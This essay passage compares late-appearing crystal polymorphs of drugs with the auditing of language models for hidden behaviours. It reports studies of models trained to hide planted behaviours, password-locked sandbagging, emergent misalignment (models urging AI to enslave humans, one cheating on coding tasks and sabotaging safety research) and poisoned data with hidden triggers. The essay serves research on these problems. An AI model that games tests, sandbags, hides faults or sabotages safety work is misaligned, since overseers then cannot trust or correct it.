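AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The agent also loses no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

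### Planted and natural behaviours

The success rates apply to real models only if natural undesired behaviours are about as hard to find as planted ones, and there are reasons to think they are harder. Minder and colleagues, as reported by Kocher and colleagues, argue that training on one narrow topic leaves strong traces that make a model unrealistically easy to audit. Mixing in unrelated training data weakens these traces, and an earlier detection method then does worse. Natural behaviours may come from small effects spread over a vast amount of training data, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

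Planted behaviours are also fairly strong. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each behaviour with 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and every model showed its behaviour more than the untrained model did. An auditor who asks the right question will therefore often see the behaviour within a few attempts. AuditBench tests whether auditors can find the right conditions, but hardly tests whether they would notice a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses under those conditions.

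In another way, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a model with a natural fault may have no tendency to hide it. The model that recommended an improvised blade did so in answer to a plain question that testers had not thought to ask. Better auditors would also raise the success rates, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

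The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% is the best evidence that the rates will not transfer directly. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Nobody knows which group a natural behaviour would resemble, if either.

Chemists can test their methods on natural cases, since every known polymorph formed without anyone planting it. For example, they can check whether a new kind of screen produces a drug's known late-appearing form. But seed crystals of that form may now be present that were absent before its discovery, and the test cannot include forms that nobody has made. AI developers could likewise check whether a new search finds faults that users reported in older models. If they kept the old models, they would avoid the seeding problem, but their test would also leave out faults that no user has noticed.

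## Whether provoking a behaviour reveals it or creates it

Researchers who suspect that a crystal form or model behaviour exists can try to provoke it. Chemists can supply a template, a surface on which molecules settle into the arrangement of the desired crystal. AI developers can fine-tune a model, training it a little further on chosen examples. Either method can quickly bring out something that a long run of ordinary trials missed. When a template works, it proves that the crystal form was already possible for that molecule. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it gives weaker proof that the original model could have produced the behaviour.

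### Growing a crystal on a related compound

Researchers have often used carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, to test screening methods. Until 2011, the molecules in all its known polymorphs paired up through hydrogen bonds. Price and colleagues recount that calculations suggested a crystal with long chains of molecules would be about as stable, and that chemists debated whether anyone could make it.

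One of the calculated chain structures had the same packing as a known crystal of dihydrocarbamazepine, which has two more hydrogen atoms than carbamazepine. Because of this match, Florence, Leech and colleagues crystallised the two compounds together in equal parts (*Control and prediction of packing motifs*, 2006), and the carbamazepine molecules formed chains. But half the molecules in that crystal were dihydrocarbamazepine, so it did not prove that carbamazepine could form such a crystal by itself.

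The proof came five years later in *A strategy for producing predicted polymorphs* (2011). Arlin, Price and colleagues let carbamazepine vapour settle on a dihydrocarbamazepine crystal, where it grew as a new polymorph, form V, whose molecules are linked in chains. Earlier screens may have contained traces of dihydrocarbamazepine, which *A predicted dimer-based polymorph of 10,11-dihydrocarbamazepine (Form IV)* (2009) describes as a recognised impurity in carbamazepine, but a dissolved trace provides no crystal surface to grow on.

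Templates can also start a cocrystal, a crystal that contains two compounds in a fixed ratio. Caffeine forms cocrystals with many relatives of benzoic acid, but over sixty years nobody had made one with benzoic acid itself. Bučar, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The curious case of (caffeine)·(benzoic acid)*, report that groups at Cambridge, Zagreb, Iowa and the drug company AbbVie also failed for several years, using methods from grinding the powders together to treating them with ultrasound. Calculations suggested that the cocrystal would be stable, so the chemists suspected that a high nucleation barrier kept it from forming.

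To get a template, they replaced hydrogen atoms in benzoic acid with fluorine atoms, which are only slightly larger. Of 19 such acids, 17 formed cocrystals with caffeine, and four of these had the packing calculated for the missing cocrystal of caffeine and benzoic acid. Before the Cambridge group could try these four as seeds, caffeine and ordinary benzoic acid began to form the cocrystal in every attempt, probably because particles of the fluorinated crystals had contaminated the laboratory. The other three groups succeeded after deliberately adding seeds.

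AbbVie's chemists had a good control because they had sealed caffeine and benzoic acid in vials before any fluorinated crystals entered their laboratory. They injected a solvent through the rubber seal and stirred the mixture, which stayed unchanged for 112 hours. They then injected a small amount of fluorinated crystals as seeds, and the mixture turned into the cocrystal within minutes. If the average wait without seeds had been 37 hours or less, a vial would have had less than a 5% chance of staying unchanged for 112 hours.

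A seed lowers the nucleation barrier but does not change the free energy of the finished crystal. Bučar and colleagues confirmed that the new crystal contained only caffeine and benzoic acid, so the seeds had started its growth without becoming part of its composition. A single success therefore refutes the claim that these two compounds cannot form a cocrystal, but it does not show how long the cocrystal would have taken to appear without a seed.

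### The argument from a little training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its token probabilities, so that the responses in the training examples become more likely. Suppose that a model has never shown some behaviour, and that it shows the behaviour often after training on a few examples. A developer might reason as follows:

1. A little training brought out the behaviour.
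2. So little training could not have built it.
3. Therefore, the behaviour was already there.

The conclusion that a behaviour was "already there" can mean two things. One is that a reasonable prompt can bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use this test for capabilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for instance, one may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French–English dictionary. An ordinary user without access to the weights could stumble on a behaviour that is already there in this sense.

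The conclusion could also mean only that a small change to the weights was enough to produce the behaviour, which follows from the first step alone. This result matters a great deal if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then make the change, but it does not show that some prompt would bring out the behaviour in the original model.

A prompt is more like a template than fine-tuning is, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning is more like adding fluorine atoms to benzoic acid, a small change that produced molecules that readily formed cocrystals with caffeine. Those cocrystals made the missing cocrystal of caffeine and benzoic acid more plausible, but they could not prove that it was possible, because they contained different molecules. To draw a conclusion about the original model from a fine-tuned one, the developer has to argue that so little training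 could not have created the behaviour.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models in which they had hidden abilities. In the coding experiment, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to solve problems well when the prompt contained the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They trained it to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when the password was absent. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

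On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples. An answer to a question with four options conveys at most two bits of information, so 300 answers convey at most 600 bits. That is far too little to contain the knowledge needed for thousands of other questions, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

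Other results support the same conclusion. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on examples written by a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, though often well short of their full ability. The extra ability could not have come from the examples. Training the models on the poor answers they already imitated also raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, but good examples had a much larger effect.

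The experiment also includes a rough comparison with a model that lacked the ability. To produce the poor answers, the researchers had fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model on about 380 coding problems, a tenth of the total. Pythia-1B still wrote poor code, whereas a single example could restore most of the locked model's ability. The comparison is imperfect because Pythia-1B is also smaller, but we would expect this difference if the example had released an ability that only the locked model had.

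Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own graded answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B's very weak answers and seldom produced a correct one to learn from. It failed when the locked model had learned to output random tokens. A chemist has a similar problem before the first crystal exists, because there is nothing to use as a seed.

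Abilities that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked after their main training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests, also found that training could recover hidden abilities. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own. Its ten test models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate a detection rate.

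*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities by steering models' internal activity instead of retraining them. Steering had failed in an earlier benchmark, but an improved version matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions for eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. An adjustment derived from one set of questions also worked on another, so it probably did not contain the answers. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

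There is good evidence, then, that a little training could not have built complex abilities. But the password experiments mainly show that a little training can bring out an ability known to be present. To infer that a behaviour was already present because it appeared after a little training, we also need to know how often the same training produces it in models that lacked it, and for undesired tendencies that can be often.

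### Bad code and broad misconduct

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that behaves differently from how its developers intend.

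In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

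None of the three comparison models showed the same misalignment. One was trained on secure code. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who asked for it, for example to teach a class. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither fine-tuning nor the insecure code was therefore enough by itself to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code made the difference.

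The training examples contained no praise of Nazis and no advice to hire a hitman, yet the fine-tuned model produced both. The 6,000 pieces of code could not have taught it what a villain would say, so it must have learned that during its original training on vast amounts of text. To that extent, the argument from a little training works.

Before the training, GPT-4o did not give harmful answers to innocent test questions at any noticeable rate, but afterwards it did. This tendency takes far less information to specify than the ability to write programs, because "give harmful answers" is a complete description for a model that can already tell which answers are harmful. A little training can therefore build a tendency from abilities the model already has.

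A closer test of whether the model already had the tendency is to put the insecure code in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. A referee notes in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the effect did not appear this way. This fits the view that the fine-tuning created the tendency, but does not prove it, since another prompt might have produced the effect.

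Some evidence also suggests that the original model influences where the tendency appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training. These recordings partly predicted how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The original model can have such a predisposition even if no prompt would make it misbehave, just as benzoic acid's shape made it likely that its fluorinated relatives would pack in a similar way.

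The effect does not depend on artificial data. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who helped discover the effect, describes a follow-up at Anthropic that stayed close to the company's normal training. A Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks, then developed other bad behaviours and tried to sabotage safety research.

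### Why training on one fault spreads to others

Follow-up work suggests that the breadth of the misconduct depends at least partly on which changes are easiest for training to make. If fine-tuning had only uncovered a hidden mode, the breadth would be a property of the original model.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared two ways for a model to fit a set of harmful examples. A narrow solution misbehaves only on the subject of the examples, while a general solution misbehaves on many subjects. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum post about the same project, explains how the researchers obtained a narrow one. While training models on bad medical advice, they penalised any change in behaviour elsewhere:

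total loss = loss on the medical examples + β × (change in answers on other subjects)

The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. Models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally, so narrow misconduct is possible. But Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable. Roughly, it fits the examples with a smaller change to the weights, and the fit holds up better when the weights are disturbed.

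Evans offers a possible reason, though he says nobody has a full explanation. The text that models learn from contains many characters who are bad in general, and hardly any who are kind and honest except when asked for Python code. Training may therefore reach the generally bad character more easily. Researchers surveyed experts before publishing the discovery, and the experts failed to predict the result. That is a reason for caution about intuitions of what a little training can or cannot create.

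The change can be remarkably small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that changes a table of weights W in the simplest possible way:

new W = W + b aᵀ

Here a and b are lists of 4,096 numbers each, so the adapter needs only 8,192 numbers to change a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million entries. For each input, the adapter measures how far the model's internal activity points in direction a and adds a proportional amount of direction b. An adapter this small can hardly contain a detailed account of how to be deceptive, so the rest of the model must supply the details. But it can make the model use those details where it previously did not.

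This kind of stability does not make the general solution a counterpart of the stable crystal form. The narrow and general solutions are two models with different weights, and comparing them shows only which is easier to reach and keep when training on harmful examples.

### Controls for a provoked behaviour

A developer who has provoked a behaviour should give the same training to a comparison model that is unlikely to have had the behaviour, such as a version of the same model from before the suspected training step. If both models begin to misbehave after the same number of examples, provoking the behaviour gives almost no evidence about whether the first model already had it.

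Suppose that one model in ten really has the behaviour, and that fine-tuning brings it out in 95% of those. If the same training also creates it in 90% of models that did not have it, the chance that the suspect had it rises only from 10% to

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.5%

If the training creates the behaviour in only 5% of the others, the chance rises to 68%. Training on insecure code would be a poor provocation, because it made even ordinary GPT-4o misbehave.

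The developer should also give copies of the suspect model the same amount of harmless training, as Betley and colleagues did with secure code, to see whether any further training would have weakened the model's usual restraint. The developer can also test for the behaviour on subjects that the examples did not cover, although emergent misalignment shows that a behaviour can spread to new subjects even if the model did not have it before.

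The most direct control is to check whether the original model also shows the behaviour. Chemists sometimes do the equivalent. Bučar and colleagues mention a crystal of the neurotransmitter GABA with water that chemists had often failed to make under ordinary conditions. They made it under high pressure, found that it survived at normal pressure, and used it to produce more at that pressure. Similarly, a developer can take examples of the behaviour from the fine-tuned model and look for them in the original.

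Importance sampling can estimate the original model's probability of producing a behaviour too rare to observe, using responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. Suppose 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a question are misaligned, and these are on average a millionth as likely under the original model. The original model's elicitation probability for that question is then 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in five million. The developer could reasonably say that fine-tuning had, for practical purposes, created the tendency, at least for that question. If the probability were instead one in a thousand, fine-tuning would have revealed a fault that users will encounter.

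This calculation covers only the questions that the developer tries, and the estimate will be too low if the original model misbehaves in ways that the fine-tuned one does not. If the developer is testing for an ability, it may be easier to search for a prompt that makes the original model demonstrate it. One success is enough to show that the model has the ability, just as one crystal is enough to show a chemist that a polymorph can form.

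Without controls, a test for one hazard can create another. AI companies train "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer every request, to find out how dangerous the models could be without safeguards. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's helpful-only models were somewhat malicious themselves, which the company had not intended. He thinks learning to help with all kinds of harm probably gave them a generally worse character. A tester who saw malice in such a version could not assume that the released model had it too.

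### Contaminated laboratories and contaminated training data

Provocation can also happen by accident, which affects what a later search can show. After the Cambridge group's unplanned success, its chemists scrubbed the benches with bleach and ethanol, cleaned the grinding jars with strong acid and alkali, and bought new glassware and chemicals, but the cocrystal kept forming for more than a year. In Zagreb, attempts without seeds worked for about six weeks after the seeding experiments and then began to fail again. At AbbVie, a mixture that had stayed unchanged in a sealed vial for 19 hours turned into the cocrystal almost as soon as the chemists took it out.

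These observations are good evidence that invisible traces can seed a crystal and persist for a long time. It is less certain how seeds travel between sites. DuPont had made a crystal form, called A, of DMP 543, its drug candidate for Alzheimer's disease. A new form, B, appeared when chemists finished the second batch at a site in Quebec. Three attempts to get form A back by adding seeds of it produced form B. Very soon afterwards, DuPont's own site in New Jersey could make only form B, and it never made form A again. Bučar and colleagues hold that when a form has spread quickly between distant sites, chemists have been able to trace the source from one site to the next. They dismiss "universal seeding", the idea that seeds are everywhere.

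Bad behaviour in one AI model could end up in the training data of another, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and people post such text online. Several experiments show that this kind of transfer is possible.

Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers, with the instruction removed, and it became misaligned, especially when questions were formatted like the training data. Numbers from a model without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect. But the "evil" sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, so a reader might have noticed something odd.

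In a stranger case that Evans describes, his team made a model prefer owls and had it write number sequences, then discarded any that might be connected with owls. A second model trained on the remaining sequences also came to prefer owls, about 60% of the time. The transfer worked when both models derived from the same original model and was much weaker or absent when they did not, so the numbers probably did not encode the preference in a way that every model could pick up. Crystal seeding also depends on a match, but a looser one, since in Zagreb even fluorinated crystals with a different packing produced the caffeine cocrystal.

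Harmful data can also look harmless. Evans's team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then called itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data did not mention politics. When such facts made up 3% of the data and had distinctive formatting, the model took on the persona only for questions with that formatting. A filter that judges each example separately would probably pass all of these facts.

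In these experiments, researchers measured transfer from data they had prepared, usually to a model they then fine-tuned on it. They did not trace a behaviour from a released model through the open web into a later one. It is therefore a conjecture that such transfer has made released models worse, although each step seems possible.

The comparison with seeds fails on quantity, because a training example does not multiply within a training run. A trace of form II could convert a whole ritonavir solution because a seed grows and sheds new seeds. A training example can multiply only across generations of models, if the model it influences writes similar text and a later model learns from that text. Diluting the examples that cause a behaviour can also confine it to certain contexts instead of removing it. Evans's team mixed poisonous fish recipes into a much larger set of normal recipes, and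 the resulting model behaved well unless a question mentioned the sea. When asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo.

AI developers can test for contamination by removing the suspect documents, training the model again and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Chemists cannot run an equivalent test. The Cambridge group, for example, could not return its laboratory to its state before the fluorinated crystals arrived. Repeating the full training of a large model is expensive, so developers would probably have to run the test on smaller models, and the result might not carry over.

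Text published after a model is finished also cannot affect it, unless that text reaches the model through a prompt or a memory file. A claim about how often a fixed model shows a behaviour therefore still holds if new text contaminates the web. The claim may not hold for the model's successor, even if the developer follows the same training procedure, because the successor may learn from different text.

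## Listing the possible forms by calculation

Screens, seeds and templates can reveal a crystal form only if it crystallises. Crystal structure prediction (CSP) can also find forms that haven't crystallised. Starting from little more than a diagram of how a molecule's atoms are connected, chemists compute the crystal structures it could form and rank them by energy. Neumann, van de Streek and colleagues point out in *How many Ritonavir cases are still out there?* that "the calculations do not suffer from kinetics". This means that a form that would take a century to appear is no harder to compute than one that appears within minutes.

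CSP can therefore support a stronger claim of absence than any screen can. With a complete list of forms and accurate energies, a chemist could say that a drug has no form more stable than the one on sale, whereas a screen can only show that nobody has found one. In practice, lists have gaps and the calculated energies contain errors, so the strength of the claim depends on how large these are.

### From a diagram to a ranked list

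Beran (2023), in *Frontiers of molecular crystal structure prediction for pharmaceuticals and functional organic materials*, describes a typical procedure. Software first generates between 100,000 and 10 million trial crystals. Each trial needs a symmetry, the dimensions of the crystal's repeating box, and the position, orientation and shape of the molecules in the box. There are 230 possible symmetries, called space groups, but the 15 to 20 most common account for over 90% of organic crystals, so a routine search uses only those. It also assumes that the crystal has one independent molecule (written Z′ = 1), meaning that the symmetry fixes the place of every other molecule once the first is in position.

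In a random trial, the molecules usually overlap or barely touch. The software shifts and turns them and resizes the box until no small change lowers the energy. Many starting points end in the same structure, so a finite number of trials can cover a continuous range of arrangements.

With so many trials, the first energy calculation has to be fast, so it uses a force field, a set of simple formulas for the attraction and repulsion between atoms. The thousand or so best structures go on to a more accurate method, and the best few hundred of those to a quantum-mechanical calculation. If an early stage wrongly rates a structure as unstable, the structure never reaches the more accurate calculations that could reveal the mistake.

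For the last handful, chemists may also estimate the free energy at a chosen temperature and pressure:

G = E + F + PV

Here E is the energy of the motionless crystal, F the contribution of its vibrations at that temperature, P the pressure and V the volume per mole. For small molecules, the vibrations usually change the energy difference between two forms by less than 2 kilojoules per mole, but this is enough to change which form is more stable at room temperature for 10–20% of them.

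Finally, chemists compare the list with the forms they have already made. If a structure that nobody has made lies below the known forms in energy, or only slightly above them, it could be a late-appearing form.

### How much a list can miss

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction (CSP) since 1999, in which participants predict structures that chemists have determined but not yet published. *Toward Routine CSP of Pharmaceuticals* (Glick, Metcalf and Swarthout, 2025) reports that the two most recent tests each included a drug-like molecule, and that only a small minority of participants generated its known forms. The successful participants used hundreds of thousands or millions of hours of processor time.

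Glick and colleagues work for Lavo Life Sciences, which offers a faster, automated method. They tried it on 49 molecules and generated matches for all 110 known forms with Z′ = 1. By the rule of three, the method misses fewer than 2.7% of such forms, or fewer than about 6% if it tends to find or miss forms of the same molecule together. This is good evidence, but the developers tested the method on forms that were already known.

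If a crystal structure prediction search is too limited, researchers can wrongly conclude that a form doesn't exist. According to Price and colleagues, this happened with the food supplement creatine. An early study with a limited search predicted only one form. A later study found two competitive structures, and two independent screens produced both. The previously known form turned out to be metastable. The first calculation for the cancer drug candidate galunisertib also missed three of its ten polymorphs, because the researchers had restricted the search to save time. A second, wider search found all ten.

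### Strychnine and the size of the gap

The poison strychnine has one known solvent-free crystal structure, and Price and colleagues report that its calculated energy is far below that of any alternative. The gap is so large that the calculation doesn't need to be very accurate, and temperature would not close it. The molecules fit together unusually well, filling 76% of the space, while the densest possible stacking of equal spheres fills 74%. The calculation agrees with experiments, in which strychnine keeps the same form when cooled to 15 degrees above absolute zero or heated until it melts, evaporates or breaks down.

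To see why the gap matters so much, suppose that a calculation places a rival structure d kilojoules per mole above the known form, and that errors in d follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

chance that the rival is really more stable = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 2, a rival 2 kilojoules above the known form has a 16% chance of being more stable. At 6 kilojoules the chance is about 0.1%, and at 10 it is about three in ten million. Nobody should take the last figure literally, because real calculations sometimes go wrong by more than a bell curve allows, but a large gap leaves room for such mistakes.

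A screen that finds no new form cannot give this reassurance, because a high nucleation barrier may have kept a more stable form from crystallising. The strychnine calculation makes such a form very unlikely, however high its barrier, provided that the search included its type of packing.

Gaps as large as strychnine's are unusual. Most drug molecules have some preferred arrangement, such as a layer held together by hydrogen bonds, but such layers can stack in several ways with almost the same energy.

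### The ritonavir landscape

Iuzzolino and colleagues at Merck asked whether present-day crystal structure prediction (CSP) would have warned Abbott about form II of ritonavir. They fitted a force field to the drug, let the molecule twist freely, and generated crystals with Z′ = 1 in 21 space groups. They then refined the best candidates with quantum mechanics and calculated their free energies at 300 K (about 27 °C). They based their margin of error on earlier comparisons between calculated and measured free energies.

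| Crystal structure | Calculated free energy above form II (kJ/mol) | Measured (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Form II | 0 | 0 |
| Form I | 1.62 | 2 to 3 |
| Most stable structure that nobody has made | 5.51 | – |
| Form IV | 13.11 | – |
| Form III | 15.42 | about 8 |

Form II came out as the most stable structure on the list. With the formula from the first section, the calculated gap between forms I and II gives a ratio of solubilities of

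exp(ΔG / RT) = exp(1,620 / (8.314 × 300)) = exp(0.65) ≈ 1.9

so the calculation would have predicted a form about half as soluble as form I. Abbott's capsules were nearly saturated with form I, so almost half the dissolved drug could have crystallised. The real difference was larger. The measured gap of 2 to 3 kilojoules corresponds to a factor of between 2.2 and 3.3, and Abbott's own measurements at 5 °C gave ratios of about 4 to 6.

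Iuzzolino and colleagues put the chance that the nearest unmade structure is more stable than form II at 0.2%, and the chance that it is more stable than form I at 2.0%. Today the first figure is reassuring because it suggests that ritonavir has no undiscovered form more stable than form II, at least among the types of crystal searched. It also agrees with Abbott's chemists, who argued from hydrogen bonds that nothing as insoluble as form II remained to be found, and adds a number to their argument.

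Both percentages imply a standard error of about 1.9 kilojoules. If the same error applies to the gap between forms I and II, there is about an 80% chance that form II really was more stable. Within one standard error, form I could be anywhere from slightly less soluble than form II to about four times as soluble. In 1995 the landscape would therefore have been a strong but not certain warning for Abbott. For a product that could not tolerate even a small loss of solubility, that should have been enough to justify more experiments.

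The landscape could also have guided those experiments. Form II combines a rare molecular shape with a more complete set of hydrogen bonds, which can be a sign that a form is stable but slow to crystallise. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest that chemists could have chosen solvents that favour the rare shape, or crystallised the drug at low supersaturation. They conclude that this work would have uncovered form II earlier and led to a more tolerant formulation, and so averted the disaster.

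That conclusion benefits from hindsight, because the Merck team knew that form II existed and that its molecules have an energetically unfavourable shape. They acknowledge that an intermediate stage of a search can discard a structure for having such a shape, and a team in 1995 would not have known to guard against this. The failure of Byrn's team suggests that more experiments might not have produced form II either.

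The search also could not have found form III, the polymorph that grows from molten ritonavir, because form III has four independent molecules. For a molecule as large as ritonavir, a search that allowed two would be hard to complete, and one that allowed more than two is not feasible at present. Form III is much less stable than form II, but the most stable form of some other compounds has several independent molecules. The 0.2% therefore applies only to the crystals in the search.

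Form III also shows that a margin of error estimated from ordinary crystals may not hold for a very disordered one. The calculation put form III 15.42 kilojoules above form II, but solubility measurements give about 8. The difference is almost four times the standard error, which should almost never happen by chance. Iuzzolino and colleagues had modelled one orderly version of form III, but in the real crystal, parts of the molecules take up different positions in different places. Such disorder can make a crystal more stable.

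A list of possible forms can also help chemists identify one they have already made. Nobody had determined the structure of form IV, which grows as very fine needles that break down in an electron beam. Iuzzolino and colleagues compared its X-ray pattern from TransForm's patent with their predicted structures and found a good match in the one ranked 20th. Measurements on 13 tiny crystals had not been enough on their own to solve the structure, but the team solved it from those measurements by using the predicted structure as a starting point.

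### Predicted forms that nobody has made

CSP usually predicts far more forms than chemists make, a problem known as over-prediction. The calculations for galunisertib gave hundreds of structures within 10 kilojoules of the most stable one, a range that includes nearly all known polymorphs, but chemists have made only ten forms of the drug. *Crystal forms in pharmaceutical applications* describes the enormous amount of work on the schizophrenia drug olanzapine, which has produced four forms, none more stable than form I.

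Some predicted structures may be physically possible but unobserved because they have not nucleated. Others are separate structures only in a calculation at absolute zero, because at room temperature the molecules move enough to pass freely from one structure to another. Errors in the calculated energies can also make an implausible structure look competitive.

Crystal structure prediction (CSP) predicts more structures than are observed, which weakens its warnings that an undesired form will appear. It can show that a structure would be stable if it formed, but chemists cannot yet calculate whether or when it will form. The extra structures do not weaken a claim that undesired forms are absent, because they only make that claim harder to establish.

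This makes it hard to estimate how many drugs could have the same problem as ritonavir. In *How many ritonavir cases are there still out there?*, Neumann and van de Streek (2018) analysed commercial CSP studies of 41 drug compounds. They concluded that for 15% to 45% of small-molecule drugs on the market, the most stable form has not been seen and something hinders its crystallisation.

Neumann and colleagues attribute the width of the range to errors in the calculated energies. They put the typical error at 0.5 kilocalories per mole, or about 2 kilojoules, and the gaps between real polymorphs are about the same size. Errors this large can easily make it seem that a more stable form is missing when none is. Suppose that a drug's known form is the most stable, and that five unmade structures lie 2 kilojoules above it. If the errors are independent, with a standard error of 2 kilojoules, each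 structure has a 16% chance of appearing more stable than the known form, and there is a 58% chance that at least one does.

Better calculations would not remove all the uncertainty, because 41 compounds are a small sample. Even if we knew for certain that 12 of them lacked their most stable form, the 95% range for all drugs would still be roughly 16% to 45%. The sample may also be atypical, because companies may be more likely to pay for a CSP study when a compound has already caused trouble, which would make the estimate too high. Neumann's company also sells such studies, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

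According to *How Many Ritonavir Cases Are Still out There?* (2019), a conference talk summary, the energy model behind the 2018 estimate ignored temperature and had other known weaknesses, and the same researchers later turned to a better model to narrow the range. The 30% that Firaha and colleagues cited in 2023 is the middle of the original range.

Beran's review describes several missing forms that became doubtful or disappeared when chemists improved the calculation. In the first landscape for gandotinib, another cancer drug candidate, the most stable form appeared to be one that was still undiscovered. Once the researchers allowed for disorder in form I, its calculated stability matched that of the predicted form. The known form I of the allergy drug loratadine likewise ranked as the most stable structure only after a correction for disorder.

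Calculations on ROY, a compound with at least fourteen polymorphs, revealed a different fault. Common quantum-mechanical methods spread electrons out too much, so they overestimate the stability of flat molecules. ROY's red and orange crystals contain flatter molecules than its yellow ones, and the resulting bias could exceed the whole energy range of its known polymorphs. After a correction, nine of the twelve most stable predicted structures were ones that chemists had already made. The same fault affects calculations on galunisertib. Despite extensive efforts, nobody has made the form predicted to be its most stable. That form may be extremely hard to crystallise, or it may not be the most stable one.

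Other cases support the idea that stable forms can stay hidden. A later calculation for rotigotine, the drug in the skin patches, started from the molecule's diagram and found form II to be 7.6 kilojoules per mole more stable than form I, compared with 7.5 in experiments. Beran suspects the close agreement was partly luck, but a gap that large would have been a clear warning because it means a twentyfold difference in solubility.

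The low end of the range seems easier to defend than the high end, because random errors and neglected disorder both tend to create false missing forms. But a search limited to simple crystals leaves out any missing forms that are more complex. Many products can tolerate a form that is half as soluble, so even a correct estimate of 30% would not mean that three drugs in ten face a crisis.

### Dalcetrapib under pressure

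The best evidence that CSP can reveal a form nobody has seen comes from predictions that chemists later confirmed. Roche had screened the drug candidate dalcetrapib extensively without finding one of its polymorphs. Price and colleagues describe a CSP study that predicted two unknown structures, both denser than the known stable form and very close to it in energy. The calculations suggested that modest pressure would make them more stable than the known form.

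High pressure favours denser crystals because of the PV term in the free energy. A denser crystal has a smaller volume per mole, so its free energy rises less as the pressure increases. If one form takes up 5 cubic centimetres less per mole than another, a pressure of 2,000 atmospheres gives it an advantage of 1 kilojoule per mole, which is often enough to reverse their order of stability.

The researchers recrystallised dalcetrapib under pressure between two diamonds, from solution and from the molten drug. This produced a new polymorph that matched a predicted structure except for some disorder in the molecule's flexible tail. The new polymorph is less stable than the known form at ordinary pressure, so it was no threat to the drug.

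In a related case, a calculation predicted a form of the hydrate of 4-aminoquinaldine, a small organic compound, that was slightly denser and more stable than the known one. Chemists made it by heating the compound under pressure in a sealed pan. It could also grow at normal pressure from certain solvents, but only if a chlorinated impurity was present, so an ordinary screen with pure material would probably have missed it.

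In both cases chemists used the calculation to choose which conditions to try. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than the ritonavir study because the researchers did not know the answer in advance. But published successes do not show how often similar attempts fail, and the long search for galunisertib's predicted form is one such failure.

### What a list of behavioural modes would require

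An equivalent of crystal structure prediction (CSP) for a language model would list the model's possible behavioural modes without needing a prompt to elicit each one. To support a claim that a mode is absent, it would need a defined space of modes, a score for ranking them and a known error in that score.

Geometry defines the space that CSP searches. There are exactly 230 space groups, so Iuzzolino and colleagues could state which kinds of crystal they had left out. Behavioural modes have no comparable system of coordinates. One could count the possible responses instead, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. The space of crystals is also enormous, but CSP can search it because many trial crystals settle into the same few structures. Similar prompts, however, do not reliably lead to the same behaviour, as the paraphrased requests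 showed.

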